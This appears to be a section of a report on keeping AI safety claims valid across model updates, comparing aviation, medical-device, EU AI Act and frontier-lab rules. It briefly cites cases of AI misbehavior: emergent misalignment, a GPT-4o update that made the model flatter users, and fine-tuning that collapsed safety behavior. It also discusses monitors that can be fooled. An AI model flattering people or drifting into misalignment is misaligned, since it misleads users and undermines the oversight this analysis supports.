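Nobody has shown how to tell which claims still hold after an update to a large neural network. Developers mostly have to test the new version to find out whether it still meets its contract, so they need new evidence for the claims they hoped to keep. They can't safely work out the affected claims from the training data either, since emergent misalignment can change a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to that data. A contract may also leave out something important. If the prescription model's contract covered only accuracy,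 version 4 would pass but still overload the pharmacist.

A cautious developer could mark every claim about the model's behavior as lapsed after each update. This is safe, but if the case relies on 3,000 trials of each version, a developer who updates the model weekly needs 156,000 trials a year. With a dynamic safety case, the developer would then have good records but still do nearly as much testing.

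The best response is to make the most important claims depend on parts that the update doesn't change. The agenda recommends doing this by surrounding a learned model with monitors, fallback controllers and other parts that engineers can check independently. Certified updates also provide a rule for which claims still hold after an update, but only for small networks and properties that engineers can state exactly.

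This reply works well for hazards that a simple device can recognize, but developers often use a learned model because no simple device can do the job. The agenda itself lists rules for carrying evidence across updates as research still to be done. The hospital could keep its claim about the 20 forbidden combinations through every update, but after each one it would need new evidence that the model catches the other dangerous prescriptions.

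## Rules for approving changes to learned systems

In aviation and medicine, developers usually need a regulator's approval before they put an update to a learned component into use. Some rules forbid the component to change between approvals, some let developers get a range of changes approved in advance, and some require new tests after particular events.

### Freezing the component

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes its main distinction between *learned AI*, components that finish training before use and then stay static, and *learning AI*, components that continue to adapt in operation. The FAA avoided the more common terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might think "online" meant connected to the internet.

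The developer of a learned component may collect data in service and train a new version, but each version needs its own safety assurance. With learning AI, nobody can check every version, so the safety argument has to cover the learning process. The Lyapunov proof for the scalar adaptive controller covers one very simple learning process. The FAA treats learning AI as a research topic and suggests that such AI may need new regulations, such as recurrent certification.

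A component's surroundings can change even after the component is frozen, so the FAA expects developers to consider at the outset all the conditions the product will meet during its life. If conditions later move outside that range, the agency handles the problem through the same in-service safety program it uses for conventional equipment.

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has limited its guidance by how much harm a failure could do. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. In its guidance of March 2024, EASA said it would initially accept components trained on labelled examples (*supervised learning*) only at levels C to E, and components trained without labels only at levels D and E. The guidance also calls for methods to detect *model drift*, the loss of accuracy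 that can follow when operating conditions move away from the training data.

EASA followed this in November 2025 with its first proposed rules on AI. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal was planned for 2026 to adapt the rules to each area of aviation. 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, a blog series, lists online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic among the exclusions.

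In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. Including reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean allowing systems to learn in flight, because a developer can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before it is installed.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for aviation systems that use machine learning. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a draft that covers only supervised learning completed before deployment, for aircraft components at assurance level C or below. The committee presents the ban on online learning as a way to limit risk. The draft differs slightly from EASA's guidance because it covers air traffic software at the second-highest assurance level, which EASA excluded in 2024.

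Work on even this narrow standard has been slow. The committee formed in 2019, and its first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. An older copy of EUROCAE's project page gives a publication target of December 2025, which the committee later moved to June 2026. As of October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

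### Approving a range of changes in advance

A manufacturer of medical software may want to retrain it several times a year, but a full review of every version would make that slow and expensive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers an alternative called a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Congress authorized such plans in December 2022, and the FDA finalized its guidance on them for AI software two years later.

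A plan has three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the intended changes, in enough detail that the manufacturer can test each one.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, including the pass marks.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes affect one another.

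In one of the FDA's examples, software monitors intensive-care patients and raises an alarm when they become unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that it still catches as many real emergencies. If the manufacturer found that the software could also predict emergencies and wanted to sell it for that purpose, it would need a new review, because the original evidence covered only recognizing emergencies that had already begun.

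The third part of the plan addresses a problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o, where several changes that looked good separately did harm together. But a manufacturer could follow a badly written plan exactly and still release a worse product. If the plan for the kidney alarm described earlier let the manufacturer retrain and test on recent hospital records, the new version would stop warning about the patients the alarm had been helping. It would still pass the test, because the alarm would have lowered the injury rate in the test records too. To catch this, the plan would have to require some test data that the alarm had not affected, such as cases from a randomized holdout.

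The manufacturer could also keep retraining the system until an unfit version passed by luck, just as a controller can keep making proposals until its monitor wrongly accepts one. A good protocol would limit the number of attempts or require new test data for each.

Plans may also allow local versions, which the manufacturer adjusts to the patients at each hospital. This could improve accuracy, but it leaves less direct evidence about each version. If 50 hospitals each have their own version, good results at 49 of them are only indirect evidence about the version at the 50th.

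The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes many uses in medicine, employment and credit. A provider must repeat its conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. When a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

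The FDA reads a manufacturer's plan before authorizing it. The AI Act lets providers of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, so a system might go on sale before anyone outside the company has checked its list of planned changes. The provider therefore decides how strict the exemption is, at least until a regulator asks for the documents.

Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which "possibly biased outputs" influence the system's future inputs, and must mitigate any loops that remain. This rule fits predictive policing well but the kidney alarm less so, because the alarm's outputs were correct and the loop arose when doctors acted on them. It's also unclear whether a model counts as continuing to learn if its developer retrains it monthly and releases each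 version separately, although this creates the same feedback loop.

None of these duties applies yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases (EASA, 2026). An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

These requirements apply to aviation indirectly. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the section of the Act that contains the feedback rule, while the exemption for planned changes is in a different section. If the proposal excludes online learning, the feedback rule may apply to very little in aircraft.

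### Testing again at a trigger

The developer of a general-purpose model can't describe every future change and use, so rules for these models instead specify events after which the developer has to reassess the model.

The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the AI Act treats as posing *systemic risk*. Developers who sign agree to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, based for example on elapsed time, training compute or wider user access. They must also update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think their argument for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include further training, access to new tools, a change in how people use the model, and serious incidents. For a developer's most capable models, the code generally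 requires an update at least every six months.

This is broader than a rule about weights, but it depends on the developer's judgment, because the developer has to suspect an important change before running the tests that would confirm it. The six-month limit helps if nobody suspects anything, although a company that updates weekly would release 26 versions in that time.

The European Commission uses training compute to decide who is responsible for a modified model. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. That may be a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it would be a poor way to decide when a change needs a safety review. Guo and colleagues found that training on 100 harmless examples could be enough to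 make a model's safety behavior collapse, and that takes a minute fraction of the original compute.

The leading American developers also began by tying evaluations to increases in compute. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for evaluations at every doubling of *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set the threshold at a fourfold increase, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements.

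All three companies have since replaced those versions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework depends less on a single number. It covers smaller updates that raise capabilities more than expected, and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

Capability triggers make sense for the dangers these frameworks mainly address, such as help with building weapons, because a model that can't do something dangerous needs fewer safeguards against it. But the triggers can miss a change in what a model tends to do. The GPT-4o update made the model flatter people without making it much more capable, and emergent misalignment doesn't require a gain in ability either. To catch such changes, a developer would have to test behavior after every update, including small ones.

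### Which changes the rules can see

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical systems controlled by learned models, warns that a safety claim can lapse without any obvious failure. It lists seven kinds of change that can cause this. The table compares these changes with three of the rules and adds two kinds that the survey doesn't list separately.

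| Change | FAA, learned AI | FDA plan | EU general-purpose code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, a new model or online adaptation | New assurance for each version; learning in service is still a research topic | No new submission if the plan covers it | New report if the change undermines the risk argument |
| Controllers, firmware or other software | Existing aircraft rules | Existing device rules, unless the plan covers it | Same test as for a new model |
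| Sensors | Existing aircraft rules | Existing device rules, unless the plan covers it | Rarely relevant |
| Tools, loads or workspace | Existing aircraft rules | Existing device rules, unless the plan covers it | New tools are a named example |
| Network, cloud or security | Existing aircraft rules | Existing device rules | Only if the risk argument suffers |
| Tasks, users or authority | May need a new approval | A new intended use normally needs a new submission | A change in use is a named example |
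| Incidents, new hazards or a wider domain | In-service safety program | Incident reports, and a new submission for a new use | Serious incidents are a named example |
| *Growing memory or context* | Unclear | Only if the plan describes it | Only if someone notices the effect |
| *New habits among the same users* | Only if monitoring shows an effect | Only if monitoring shows an effect | Only if someone notices the effect |

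The rules work best for deliberate changes. When a developer installs new weights, there is a new file to compare with the old one, a date, and a person who can be required to ask permission. They are harder to apply to gradual changes that nobody decides to make. If a pharmacist slowly starts checking prescriptions less carefully, no document records when this became dangerous.

Memory is a harder case because the FAA's two categories don't clearly cover it. The four-legged robot in the RMA experiments had fixed weights but continually revised its estimate of the ground and its load. An engineer could call it learned AI because its training was over, or learning AI because its behavior adapted in operation. If the robot counts as learned AI, the safety evidence should cover every estimate it might form. That may be feasible when the estimate is a short list of numbers, as it is for the robot,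 but it isn't for an office assistant that can store any text it reads.

Regulators could make some of these changes easier to see by approving a whole configuration instead of a set of weights. In *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a claim about a robot applies only to a stated combination of software version, task, body, surroundings, authority and evidence. Before the robot starts a task, software checks that the evidence covers the current combination. The same check could stop an AI office assistant from using a tool added after the last evaluation. Memory changes all the time, so a regulator could instead limit how much an agent may store, or how many steps it may take, before somebody tests it again from its current state.

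Treating every change alike would waste effort. The survey recommends an impact analysis for each safety-relevant change. This is followed by a few targeted tests if the change is minor, or a new evaluation of the whole system if it affects the robot's body, its physical authority or its core behavior. The developer has to judge which changes are minor, but for a large neural network this is often hard to know without running the tests. A small update to a language model should probably get more than a few targeted tests until developers can predict its effects better.

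User habits remain the weakest point because no configuration file records them. EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect data drift, misuse and unexpected behavior after deployment. The question is sensible, but monitoring can show that the pharmacist is checking less carefully only if the hospital measures her checks, for example by occasionally adding a harmless fake error to see whether she catches it.

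### How often to update

A frozen model gets worse as its surroundings change, and every update might introduce a new fault. A simple calculation shows how these costs compare. Suppose a hospital's frozen model misses 10 more dangerous prescriptions per month for each month since its last update. Suppose also that an update resets this to zero, but introduces faults that cause 20 extra misses on average before anyone fixes them. With an update every $T$ months, the extra misses per month are

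$$5T + \frac{20}{T}.$$

Updating every two months is best, with 20 extra misses per month, compared with 25 for monthly updates and about 33 for updates every six months. If better testing cut the harm from each update to 5 misses, the best interval would fall to one month and the total to 10 per month. Better testing therefore lets a developer update more often as well as more safely.

A real hospital wouldn't know these numbers, and averages can hide a rare update that does enormous harm. But the calculation suggests that one update schedule won't suit every product. A network that finds runways can stay frozen for a long time because runways look much the same from year to year, but a fraud detector needs more frequent updates because criminals change their methods to get around it.

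Approval rules also slow down repairs. Waymo took eight weeks to finish installing a fix after it found the first case of its cars passing stopped school buses. A requirement to approve every version might have kept the faulty software off the road if the tests had included an encounter with a bus that revealed the fault. If the tests had missed it, the fix would also have needed approval, and the cars would have kept passing stopped school buses for longer.

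Regulators can reduce this delay by treating restrictions differently from new capabilities. A rule could let a developer immediately narrow a system's domain (as Waymo did after the flood), remove a tool or return to an approved version, and explain the decision afterward. The developer would still need to provide evidence before restoring the system's old permissions. It would also need to check that the restriction was safe, since a rollback can cause new failures and some patients or passengers may depend on the service.
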